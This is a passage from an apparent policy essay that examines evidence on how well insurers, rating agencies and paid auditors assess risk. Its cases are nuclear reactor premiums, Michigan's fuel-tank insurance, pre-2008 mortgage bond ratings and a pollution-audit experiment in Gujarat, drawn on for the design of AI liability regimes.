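Here P is the yearly chance of a large loss at one reactor, R is the premium, N is the share of the premium that covers expenses, F is the share of all losses that comes from large accidents, and S is the average payout in such an accident. A adjusts for other influences on the price, such as interest earned on premiums before claims are due.

For liability cover, they took 30% off the average premium of $380,000 for expenses, leaving $266,000. They attributed 99% of that, about $263,000, to large accidents, and put the average payout in one at $73 million to $93 million. Dividing the $263,000 by the payout gives a chance between 1 in 277 and 1 in 353, before any adjustment for A. With a range of premiums and the adjustments included, they got 1 in 219 to 1 in 571 for liability cover, and 1 in 307 to 1 in 622 for commercial insurance of the reactors themselves.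 They settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

The prices charged by the utilities' own insurers gave much less precise estimates of accident risk. NEIL's prices were consistent with a probability anywhere from 1 in 64 to 1 in 757, because it could demand further payments from its members after an accident and so did not need to collect the full cost in advance.

The government's Reactor Safety Study, often called the Rasmussen report, instead traced the sequences of equipment failures and operator errors that could melt a reactor core and estimated the probability of each. Its overall estimate was 1 in 20,000, with a 90% confidence interval from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Chernick and colleagues calculated that if 1 in 20,000 were correct and every core melt used up the full $160 million of liability cover, the cover would have cost about $12,700 a year, while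 insurers were charging thirty times that on average.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different events. An accident can be very expensive without releasing much radiation. The release at Three Mile Island was relatively small, yet the liability insurers had paid or settled about $28 million by 1981 and reserved another $50 million. The Rasmussen team did not try to estimate every accident that could wreck a reactor, and assumed that such accidents were much more common than the ones they studied. Chernick and colleagues also suggested that their own model of premiums might be missing something, that the Rasmussen figure might be biased, or that insurers might have held a different opinion.

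### What else the premium pays for

An insurer charges more than it expects to pay in claims, so a high premium doesn't necessarily mean that it expects many accidents. The calculation already allows for some of this margin, since the 30% deduction for liability cover included 2.5% for profit and contingencies and 7.5% for catastrophes. The commercial property pool's actual expenses from 1957 to 1979 were only 16.5% of premiums, so a 30% deduction may have been too large and the implied accident rate too low.

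The liability pool also promised to refund, after ten years, any unused money set aside for losses. If insurers privately thought accidents very unlikely, they would have expected to refund most of what they set aside. But at 1980 interest rates, a dollar refunded ten years later was worth 34 cents, so even if the refund were certain, it would lower the implied accident rate by only about a third.

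A charge for uncertainty is harder to remove. Insurers had very little experience of reactor accidents, and they tend to charge extra when they have little evidence. Chernick and colleagues assumed no such charge beyond the 30%, though they admitted they could not measure it. They reasoned that even a total loss would not have hurt the insurers much. In 1980 the most the commercial pools could have lost in one accident was $460 million, and foreign reinsurers would have paid half. The remaining $230 million was about 4% of the annual profits, and less than 1% of the net worth, of the American insurers they examined. Most insurers barely mentioned Three Mile Island in their 1979 annual reports, and often wrote more about particular hurricanes.

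This makes a large extra charge less likely but weakens the case for trusting the estimate. If a reactor accident would cost an insurer less than a bad hurricane season, the insurer has only a modest reason to spend money on estimating the probability accurately. Competition did not hold prices down either, because reactor owners had to buy liability cover and only the pool sold it.

Even so, for insurers to have agreed with the Rasmussen report, they would have had to charge fifty times their expected losses, or ten times at the most pessimistic end of the report's range. If they charged three times their expected losses, they believed the accident rate was about 1 in 1,200. A margin for uncertainty can explain some of the gap between the insurers' rate and the report's, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it.

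### Prices set after Three Mile Island

The timing of the premiums is a more serious problem. By early 1981, American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), with one accident that ended a plant's life. Leaving out the small early reactors reduces the total to 416. Anyone could have reached a rate close to 1 in 400 by dividing one accident by either total. The accident, at Three Mile Island, also influenced the other numbers in the calculation, because Chernick and colleagues used its costs to choose the size of a large payout and the share of losses that came from large accidents. The 1981 figure mostly shows that insurers' prices were in line with an accident that had already happened, although Trout cites it as a sign of their accuracy in advance.

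Testing the insurers' foresight requires a price from before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Chernick and colleagues mention one in a footnote. In 1973 Denenberg took the liability pool's rate for the last million dollars of cover, subtracted 42% for expenses and derived a 1 in 1,700 chance of an accident large enough to use up the whole policy. The chance of any serious accident should be higher, since even Three Mile Island had used up only about half of the 1981 limit, counting reserves. Chernick and colleagues did not adopt his method, and pointed out that operators had to buy the full amount anyway, so the insurers may have had no particular reason to price the last million correctly.

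Denenberg's figure is still about twelve times the rate in the Rasmussen report, and he derived it six years before the accident. It is better evidence than the 1981 premiums for the view that insurers saw a danger the government's experts underestimated. But it depends on a single price, and insurers may have charged more for uncertainty in 1973, when they had even less information.

If the Rasmussen figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year had been right, the chance of at least one accident in 517 reactor-years would have been about 2.6%. At a rate of 1 in 1,700 it would have been 26%, and at 1 in 400, 73%. Three Mile Island therefore counts strongly against the Rasmussen figure, at least for the reactors of the 1970s, but one accident is too little evidence to show whether the insurers of 1973 or those of 1981 were closer to the true rate.

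### The NRC's review of 1992

Trout cites a later NRC review, Taylor's (1992) *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, as proof that the insurers' figure was more accurate. The NRC's chairman had asked how the probability of a core melt had changed since the 1970s, and why. The report does not compare the insurers' figure with any other, and it never mentions insurers or premiums.

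To answer him, the staff took malfunctions and mishaps that had occurred and estimated the chance that each would have led to reactor core damage. They added up these chances for each year and divided by the number of reactor-years to get a yearly index. A few events dominated the results for the 1970s. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant made up 93% of the total for 1975, and a loss of cooling water at Rancho Seco made up 86% for 1978. Three Mile Island made up essentially all of the total for 1979, although the staff had identified 34 events that year. Nothing comparable happened in the 1980s, and the index fell sharply.

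Taylor trusted the downward trend but warned that the absolute level was very uncertain. Many plants had no risk assessment of their own, so the staff had to use generic data. They also left out earthquakes, floods and high winds. With its level this uncertain, the index cannot be used to choose between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000.

An earlier report in the same series did estimate the rate of severe core damage. According to a notice from the NRC (1982), it put the rate at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or between about 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 reactor-years. This supports the insurers' figure but isn't independent of it, because Three Mile Island is one of the three events that contributed most to the estimate.

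INPO objected that this estimate was thirty times too high, according to a letter in the files of the NRC (1983). Its reviewers included operating time up to 1982 but added no new mishaps from 1979 onwards, and they gave plants credit for repairs made after the accident. The industry had an interest in a low number, but crediting repairs was reasonable, since fixing a reactor's known faults should make it safer.

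| Estimate | Event counted | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Denenberg, from 1973 liability prices | Accident that uses up the liability cover | 1 in 1,700 |
| Rasmussen report, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Operating record to early 1981 | Accident that closes a reactor | 1 in 416 to 1 in 517 |
| Chernick and colleagues, from 1981 premiums | Large insured loss | About 1 in 400 |
| Precursor report, 1982 | Severe core damage | 1 in 220 to 1 in 590 |
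| INPO's revision of that report | Severe core damage, with repairs credited | About 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 17,600 |

The later record suggests that INPO was right to expect an improvement. The United States has run roughly 100 commercial reactors for four decades since then without another core-damage accident. At a steady rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, it would have had about ten. Trout observes that nuclear insurance has been profitable and counts this in the insurers' favour, but insurers who went on charging for 1 in 400 would also have made a great deal of money while badly overestimating the danger.

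### Who made reactors safer

Taylor mainly credited the regulator for any large gains in reactor safety after 1979, though insurers might deserve some credit even if their estimates were ordinary. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes that made the backup cooling-water system between 5 and 100 times as reliable. Operators got clearer control rooms, training on realistic simulators, and emergency procedures they could follow without first working out what had gone wrong.

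Taylor also credited INPO, whose inspectors spread good practice between plants and helped reduce sudden automatic shutdowns. A typical reactor had about six of these a year in the early 1980s, according to a later NRC report, and the average had dropped to about 1.6 by 1990. Taylor wrote that nobody could measure how much of the overall improvement came from the NRC, from INPO or from individual companies. He was the NRC's chief of staff operations, so he had a reason to praise its work. He still credited the industry's efforts, but not those of the insurers.

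INPO shows that companies can have strong financial reasons to police one another without an outside insurer. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to harsh but private reviews by other companies' staff and to the involvement of top executives from every nuclear station. An accident at one plant can damage the whole industry's prospects, as Three Mile Island did. Through the Price-Anderson charge, every owner also helps pay directly for a large accident at someone else's reactor.

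Owners also have a lot to lose at their own plants. *Coping with nuclear power risks*, an analysis based on the Rasmussen report's estimates, found that the expected cost of wrecked equipment and lost electricity was large compared with the expected harm to the public. According to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*, utilities now insure nearly all of their nuclear property through NEIL, which holds enough money to pay for two losses at its full limit and promotes safer practices among its members. But the utilities own NEIL, and it covers their own losses rather than their neighbours'.

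ANI does cover harm to people near a plant, but its $500 million limit gives it little reason to estimate how bad the worst accidents could be. If a stronger containment building turned a $50 billion accident into a $5 billion one, the public would be spared $45 billion of harm, but ANI would still pay $500 million. Anyone copying Price-Anderson for AI would face the same problem.

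## Fuel-tank leaks under state funds and private insurers

Leaks from the underground fuel tanks at American petrol stations are common enough to show whether an insurer's prices change behaviour, whereas reactor accidents are too rare. In 1995 Michigan closed a public fund that had paid for these leaks in return for a flat fee, and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Neighbouring Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states and found that leaks fell further in Michigan.

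### Flat fees and public money

Before 1990 nearly all of these tanks had a single wall of bare steel, which corrodes underground. If nobody stops a leak, it grows and can spread into drinking water. Cleaning up even a small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 in the early to mid-1990s. A substantial one could easily cost more than a small station was worth, so many owners were judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the full damages they might owe.

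Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) explain in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines after a leak don't deter station owners who can't pay them. Safety rules backed by fines fail too, because regulators lack the staff to monitor every station. The paper finds that insurance can still lead firms to take the right amount of care, because the premium is due before any leak, while the station can still pay it, and the insurer can check the tanks.

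In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for clean-ups and for harm to other people. An owner could buy at least $1 million of cover per leak or join a state fund that offered comparable cover. EPA (2014) also lists options such as trust funds and letters of credit, but says owners mainly use insurance or state funds. Station owners had protested that private cover was scarce and expensive, and many states created funds in response. Owners typically paid these funds $100 per tank a year, but most of the money came from a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon.

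The fee was the same for a rusting 30-year-old tank and a new fibreglass one, so owners could not lower it by replacing a dangerous tank or proving that a tank was safe. The people running the fund had none of their own money at stake. They could sometimes refuse to pay owners who had broken the technical rules, but William Foskett, an EPA official, told Yin and colleagues that they didn't always do so. Owners and legislators regarded the money as an entitlement, and refusing it would have left the ground polluted.

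### What private insurers charged for

Private insurers asked about the tanks and priced the answers. These are three insurers' yearly premiums in 1997 for a station with three tanks:

| Tank system | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 fibreglass, double-walled pipes, automated monitoring | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| 1991 coated steel, corrosion protection, automated monitoring | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
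| 1985 bare steel, corrosion protection, manual monitoring | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| 1975 bare steel, no corrosion protection, manual monitoring | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

To get these prices, owners had to supply facts that did not affect a state fund's fee, including each tank's age and material and the station's history of leaks. At renewal they had to declare past leaks in detail, and the insurer could rescind the policy if they hid one. Insurers also encouraged owners to produce new information by charging less for stations with better leak detection and giving owners incentives to hire particular outside firms for testing and maintenance.

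Some premium savings were large enough to justify new equipment. At 2004 rates from Zurich, a large insurer, a double-walled tank saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value, and cost at most about $3,000 more than a single-walled one. Replacing three 25-year-old single-walled tanks cut the yearly premium by about $3,300, while doing the work a year early cost the owner roughly $2,700, mainly in interest. Under a flat fee, the owner would have paid the same $2,700 with no reduction in the fee.

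The insurers knew more than the flat fee reflected, but they disagreed. For the 1985 system, insurer A charged more than twice as much as insurer B, although A's policy had the higher deductible. Insurer C charged the same for the two newest systems despite their different materials.

It is also unclear whether the premiums were set at the right level overall, because Yin and colleagues did not compare them with payouts. From 1996 to 2003 Michigan had 5.78 leaks a year per 100 active facilities. At $60,000 per clean-up, that comes to about $3,500 per facility a year, which is within the range of premiums in the table. At $125,000, the average that Yin and colleagues use, it comes to about $7,200, more than any premium in the table. Insurers may have charged too little, or they may have avoided paying for contamination that began before their cover did.

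### The change in leaks

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan needed another $234 million but faced public opposition to higher fuel taxes, and in 1994 it voted to close its fund to new claims. From 1 July 1995 its tank owners needed private insurance. Where a subsidised fund existed, both safe and dangerous stations used it because it was cheaper for everyone, so adverse selection does not distort the comparison.

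Yin and colleagues used state records of about 236,000 tanks and all the leaks reported from 1990 to 2003. The records included closed facilities, so stations that shut down stayed in the count. The researchers left out 1995, when the rules changed halfway through the year. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the average before with the average after, then subtracted the change in a neighbouring state to remove region-wide trends.

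| Leaks a year per 100 facilities, open or closed | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −3.95 | −60.6% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −2.42 | −46.2% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −1.77 | −49.0% |

Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, with a standard error of 0.15, and by 2.18 more than Indiana's. The smaller figure is 23% of Michigan's original rate. It amounts to about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years, and around $400 million saved in clean-up costs.

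This calculation assumes that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's. But Michigan started from a higher rate and had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have fallen to 3.50. The switch would then have prevented 0.94 leaks per 100 facilities, or a little under 2,000 leaks over the eight years. That is still a large effect, but only about three-fifths of the published estimate.

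The standard error also makes the result look more certain than it is. Because the records cover every facility rather than a sample, the standard error mainly accounts for mistakes in the records, not for other reasons one state might improve faster than another. Illinois and Indiana both kept their funds, but their changes still differed by 0.65, more than four times the standard error. Michigan's lead over Illinois is more than twice as large as that difference, but because only one state switched, we can't tell how often a gap that large would appear without a switch. Yin and colleagues wanted others to repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their funds to new claims.

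### Closures, older tanks and unreported leaks

Many stations closed in both states, and a closed station rarely reports a leak. Between 1990 and 2003 the share of facilities still active fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. But the stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more, with about 18 leaks a year per 100 active facilities before closing, against 10 in Illinois. Yin and colleagues attribute about half of Michigan's lead over Illinois to the closing of these leakier stations, and the other half to stations that stayed open throughout. High premiums could explain both, since an owner who faced a $5,610 premium, or was refused coverage, had to replace the old tanks, pay the premium or close.

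Federal rules may also explain some of Michigan's improvement. They required every tank to have corrosion protection by December 1998, and Michigan had the oldest tanks, with a median age of 14 years in 1990 against 11 in Illinois. Michigan would probably have improved the most even if it had kept its fund. But that would explain only why Michigan caught up with Illinois, not why it overtook it. Among stations open throughout, Michigan's leak rate fell from 8.08 per 100 to 3.51, while Illinois's fell from 6.27 to 3.72. Michigan ended slightly lower even though its stations still had more tanks over 20 years old.

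Owners might also have stopped reporting leaks. Zurich, a private insurer, raised an owner's premium by 10% to 20% after a reported leak, whereas a state fund's fee stayed the same. Yin and colleagues doubt that underreporting explains much. Hiding a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, buyers usually tested a site before purchase, and state inspectors visited 30% to 40% of facilities each year in both Michigan and Illinois. EPA officials saw no sign that privately insured owners reported less. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence does not rule out concealment.

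Owners who knew the fund was closing also had a reason to report old leaks while it would still pay. Leaving out 1995 excludes any such reports made that year, but not those made in 1994. Yin and colleagues found that no single year accounts for the result.

The best evidence against concealment is the number of old tanks, because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting a leak. At stations open throughout, the average number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed at 1.0 in Michigan, while it rose by 31% in Illinois and 15% in Indiana. Michigan's owners seem to have replaced or removed old tanks faster, though it is less certain how many leaks this prevented.

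### Risk-based prices and the accuracy of data

The study counts leaks and does not test whether anyone's data became more accurate, but its appendix has some suggestive figures. Among tanks still in use in 2004, state records lacked an installation date for about 4% in Michigan, 18% in Illinois and 35% in Indiana. A tank's age was one of the main things private insurers charged for, whereas Illinois and Indiana never charged for it. But Michigan may have kept better records all along, and an Illinois official suggested that the missing dates there might just not have been processed yet.

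Tanks were also easy to assess. An insurer could predict leaks from a tank's age and material, which the owner could document cheaply, and enough tanks leaked every year for insurers to check their predictions. Frontier AI developers have no comparable record of losses.

The study also doesn't separate the effect of private capital from the effect of risk-based prices, because Michigan introduced both at once. A public fund could charge more for old tanks. In 1991, Congress similarly required the federal deposit insurer to base each bank's premium on its risk. Michigan's experience shows that it matters whether dangerous clients pay more. Private insurers have to charge them more to avoid losing money, while a legislature can choose not to.

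### Pollution insurance in China

Michigan's owners moved from nearly free public cover to private cover priced by risk, so the study cannot show whether insured firms are safer than uninsured ones. Research on Chinese factories comes closer to that question, and some of it is discouraging. In *New evidence of moral hazard*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) used China's staged introduction of environmental liability insurance to show that firms made significantly less effort to treat their water pollution once the policies took effect. They interpreted this as moral hazard. The effect was weaker where officials supervised firms strictly.

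Other results are more favourable. *Environmental pollution liability insurance pilot policy and enterprise green transformation* found that a 2008 pilot scheme helped listed companies become greener, although that is a broader and vaguer outcome than the treatment of waste water. Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, studied electroplating and circuit-board firms in Shenzhen, which were required to buy the insurance. These firms' environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72%, relative to other industries and a neighbouring city. Only about half bought a policy, and insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones. Cassidy and colleagues suspect moral hazard here as well. They think violations fell even among the uninsured because firms expected their future premiums to depend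 on their records.

Trout's distinction between rare and frequent accidents cannot fully explain these results, since tank leaks were common. His point that insurance weakens a firm's existing good reasons to take care fits them better. A Chinese factory that could pay for its own pollution had such a reason before it bought insurance, whereas Michigan's station owners had already passed most of their losses to the taxpayer.

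## Credit ratings, bond insurance and an audit experiment: who pays the assessor

American bond markets have had assessors with capital at stake and assessors without it, so they give a clearer view of what an assessor's own money contributes than Michigan's switch to private insurance, which can't isolate that effect. Credit rating agencies grade bonds for a fee and guarantee nothing, while bond insurers promise to pay if the borrower doesn't. Before the 2008 financial crisis, both judged many bonds backed by home loans to be far safer than they were. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists got pollution auditors to report much more truthfully without any insurance, mainly by changing who chose and paid them.

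### From investors' subscriptions to borrowers' fees

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower, called the issuer, usually knows more about its chances of repaying than the investors do. In 1909 John Moody began publishing grades for bonds, mostly railroad bonds, and investors paid for them by buying his manuals. According to White's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, three competitors had followed by 1924, two of which later merged to form Standard & Poor's (S&P). On S&P's scale the safest bonds get AAA, and anything from BBB upwards counts as investment grade.

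Regulators then made the grades matter even to investors who did not trust them. In 1936 the federal government barred banks from buying bonds rated below investment grade by "recognized rating manuals". State regulators later based insurance companies' capital requirements on the ratings of their bonds, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did the same for securities firms. The SEC counted only ratings from agencies it recognised. It started with Moody's, S&P and Fitch and added only four more in the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the number to three.

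In the early 1970s the big rating agencies began charging issuers instead of investors. White writes that nobody has established why. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a ratings manual without paying for it. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had also shocked the bond markets, which may have made issuers more willing to pay for a good rating.

The agencies risked little of their own money on the accuracy of their ratings. They call their ratings opinions, which lets them claim the free-speech protection of a newspaper publisher when investors sue, and S&P's standard disclaimer told users not to rely on its ratings when investing. S&P did pay almost $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's $864 million in 2017, to settle government claims over their pre-crisis ratings, but that was about a decade after they issued the worst of them.

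### S&P's change of payer in 1974

Moody's started charging issuers four years before S&P did, so during those years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to isolate the effect of the payer by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P switched in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market would have affected both agencies, so it cannot explain why S&P's ratings caught up with Moody's.

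S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. These were bonds likely to bring in higher fees and bonds from weaker borrowers, who had more reason to want a better grade. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

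Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974, but it is hard to see why correcting that would have favoured the bonds that brought in larger fees. The study is good evidence that the payer influences the grade, although the effect it found, a fifth of a category, is too small to turn a risky mortgage bond into an AAA one.

### Shopping for a grade on mortgage securities

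By the 2000s, the agencies earned much of their income from rating a newer kind of bond, repaid from homeowners' loan payments. An investment bank would buy thousands of home loans and sell bonds backed by them. Junior bonds took the first losses, and senior bonds lost money only if losses exceeded the whole junior layer. The agency told the bank how thick the junior layer had to be for the senior bonds to get AAA. A thinner layer let the bank sell more AAA bonds, which investors would buy at a lower interest rate.

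Issuers can get a lenient grade this way even when every agency is honest. Suppose the junior layer needs to be 20% of the total, and three agencies estimate 15%, 20% and 25%. Their average is correct, but the issuer hires the agency that said 15%. This resembles the winner's curse among insurers, except that the agency keeps its fee when it is wrong.

If investors require two ratings, the bank will choose the two most lenient agencies but must still satisfy the stricter of the two, which in this example gives the correct 20%. Shopping around for ratings does much more harm if the agencies lower their standards to win clients back, or if they all make the same mistake.

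A few investment banks brought the rating agencies a large share of their mortgage work, so losing one of them was expensive. Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000, and some of its employees later told Congress that managers had then put revenue and market share ahead of its reputation. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two statistical studies that also suggest business interests affected ratings. John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bonds backed by a pool of other bonds or loans, often the riskier layers of mortgage securities. The agency's internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl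 and Han Xia compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The agencies also shared an error that had less to do with fees. White describes their initial assumptions as too optimistic, especially for mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. Many of the borrowers were counting on house prices to keep rising and could not repay when prices began falling in mid-2006.

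### How the AAA grades turned out

Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. A downgrade means only that the agency thinks losses are more likely. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later followed the payments on American mortgage securities and found that those rated AAA had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. Losses on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were much larger.

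The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for ratings. It finds that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, lower-rated bonds defaulted more often over ten years than higher-rated ones, which shows that the agencies ranked the bonds in roughly the right order. But an agency can rank bonds correctly and still describe a one-in-ten risk as a one-in-a-thousand risk. Banks and insurers that used the ratings to decide how much capital to hold needed accurate risk levels as well as a correct ranking.

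White defends the issuer-pays model by pointing to its history. The agencies adopted it in the early 1970s, and it did not "blow up" until decades later, so he puts most of the blame on the rules that forced banks and other institutions to follow the ratings. Without those rules, he argues, professional bond managers could have used any source they trusted. But S&P's ratings rose as soon as issuers began paying, so the long quiet period does not show that the model was harmless. It does suggest that the damage depends on the market. An ordinary company borrows only occasionally, whereas an investment bank selling mortgage securities needed ratings constantly and could take a lot of business to another agency.

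Charging investors would not fully solve the problem either, because investors only want accurate grades if they expect to bear the losses themselves. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher yields. Investors who must hold highly rated bonds, or hold extra capital against the rest, can also gain from a lenient grade, because it lets them earn more interest without breaking the rule.

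### Insurers that guaranteed the same bonds

Bond insurers should have had the strongest reason to want accuracy, because they had to make any payments the bond issuer missed. Ambac and MBIA started in the early 1970s by guaranteeing the bonds of American towns and states, which rarely default. Both later expanded into mortgage securities and CDOs. American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurance companies, took on similar risks through credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a bond defaults. The law did not treat these swaps as insurance, so no insurance regulator made AIG set money aside for them.

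The companies' annual reports for 2007 and 2008 give approximately these figures:

| | Guaranteed at the end of 2007 | Capital behind the guarantees | Reported net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambac | $520 billion | Roughly $15 billion to pay claims | $8.9 billion in 2007–08 |
| MBIA | $680 billion | Roughly $15 billion to pay claims | $4.6 billion in 2007–08 |
| AIG | Over $500 billion in swaps, about $78 billion of it on CDOs backed largely by mortgages | $96 billion in shareholders' equity, which also supported all its other business | $99 billion in 2008 |

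Ambac and MBIA lost their AAA ratings in 2008 and, as a result, most of their ability to sell new guarantees. Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. AIG's swaps required it to hand over cash as security when the insured bonds lost market value or its own credit rating fell, so the swaps could ruin it before many of the bonds had missed a payment. AIG ran out of cash in September 2008, and the government committed up to $182 billion to support it.

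AIG's total loss overstates its mistake on mortgages, because the company also lost heavily on other investments. The government eventually recovered more than it had put in. Still, the head of the unit that sold the swaps told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on them.

### Why their own capital did not make them accurate

Ambac could have run out of resources after losing about 3% of what it had guaranteed, and MBIA after losing just over 2%. Those resources might have been enough if the bonds had failed independently, as the bonds of different towns mostly do, but mortgage securities all depended on house prices.

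Suppose, for example, that an insurer has $3 billion in capital and guarantees a hundred bonds of $1 billion each, and each bond has a 1% chance of becoming worthless this year. On average, bondholders will lose $1 billion before any insurance payments. If the bonds fail independently, the insurer pays about $980 million of that on average and has a less than 2% chance of owing more than its capital.

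If the bonds can only fail together, there is a 1% chance that the insurer owes $100 billion. It would pay its $3 billion and go bankrupt. Its own average loss is $30 million a year, and the bondholders bear the other $970 million. An insurer that charged $100 million a year for all these guarantees, a tenth of the true expected loss, would on average lose about $880 million a year in the first case but make $70 million a year in the second. Because its limited capital caps its losses, as a low policy limit would, the insurer has less reason to find out how likely a general collapse is.

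Thin capital explains what happened to Ambac and MBIA better than it explains AIG's failure, since AIG's equity was larger than all its swaps on CDOs. AIG failed more because of how it measured the risk. It estimated how many bonds would default and gave too little attention to the cash it might have to hand over long before they did. The bond insurers chose senior bonds partly because the rating agencies had rated them highly, and the agencies also decided how much capital an insurer needed to keep its own AAA rating. When the agencies underestimated the risk of mortgages, they also underestimated the capital needed to guarantee them.

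Pay in AIG's swaps unit made things worse by creating Parsons's underwriting hazard on a very large scale. Staff shared roughly a third of the unit's profits each year, although claims might come much later.

The bond insurer Assured Guaranty had guaranteed few of the worst CDOs, and it stayed in business and bought a large rival in 2009. It benefited from judging the risk better than other insurers, but only after they had issued hundreds of billions of dollars in guarantees.

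Weil compares AI verifiers paid by developers to the rating agencies. He accepts that bearing risk is not enough to make an assessor reliable, and he wants insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover. But someone has to estimate those losses to set the amount, and in the 2000s the insurers, the agencies and most regulators made similar errors, so a capital requirement based on the same mistaken model would not have saved Ambac.

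### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Weil also considers risk-bearing necessary for good verification. The Gujarat experiment puts that in doubt, because its auditors insured nobody.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

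Working with the state regulator, the economists randomly divided 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. The other 233 had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random and paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

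In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges repeated measurements at some control plants too, without warning the auditors.

In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their boiler smoke. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded it. The auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all air and water pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

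The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges. The improvement does not seem to have come from attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and these firms reported more violations at the plants that could not dismiss them.

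### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, gives this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from cleaner waste water. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

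The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because an honest report put them at the most risk of punishment. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's power cut off over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. The average reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty control plants. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

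The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The timing of one shift in the results hints that the accuracy bonus had an effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all auditors in that group at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump.

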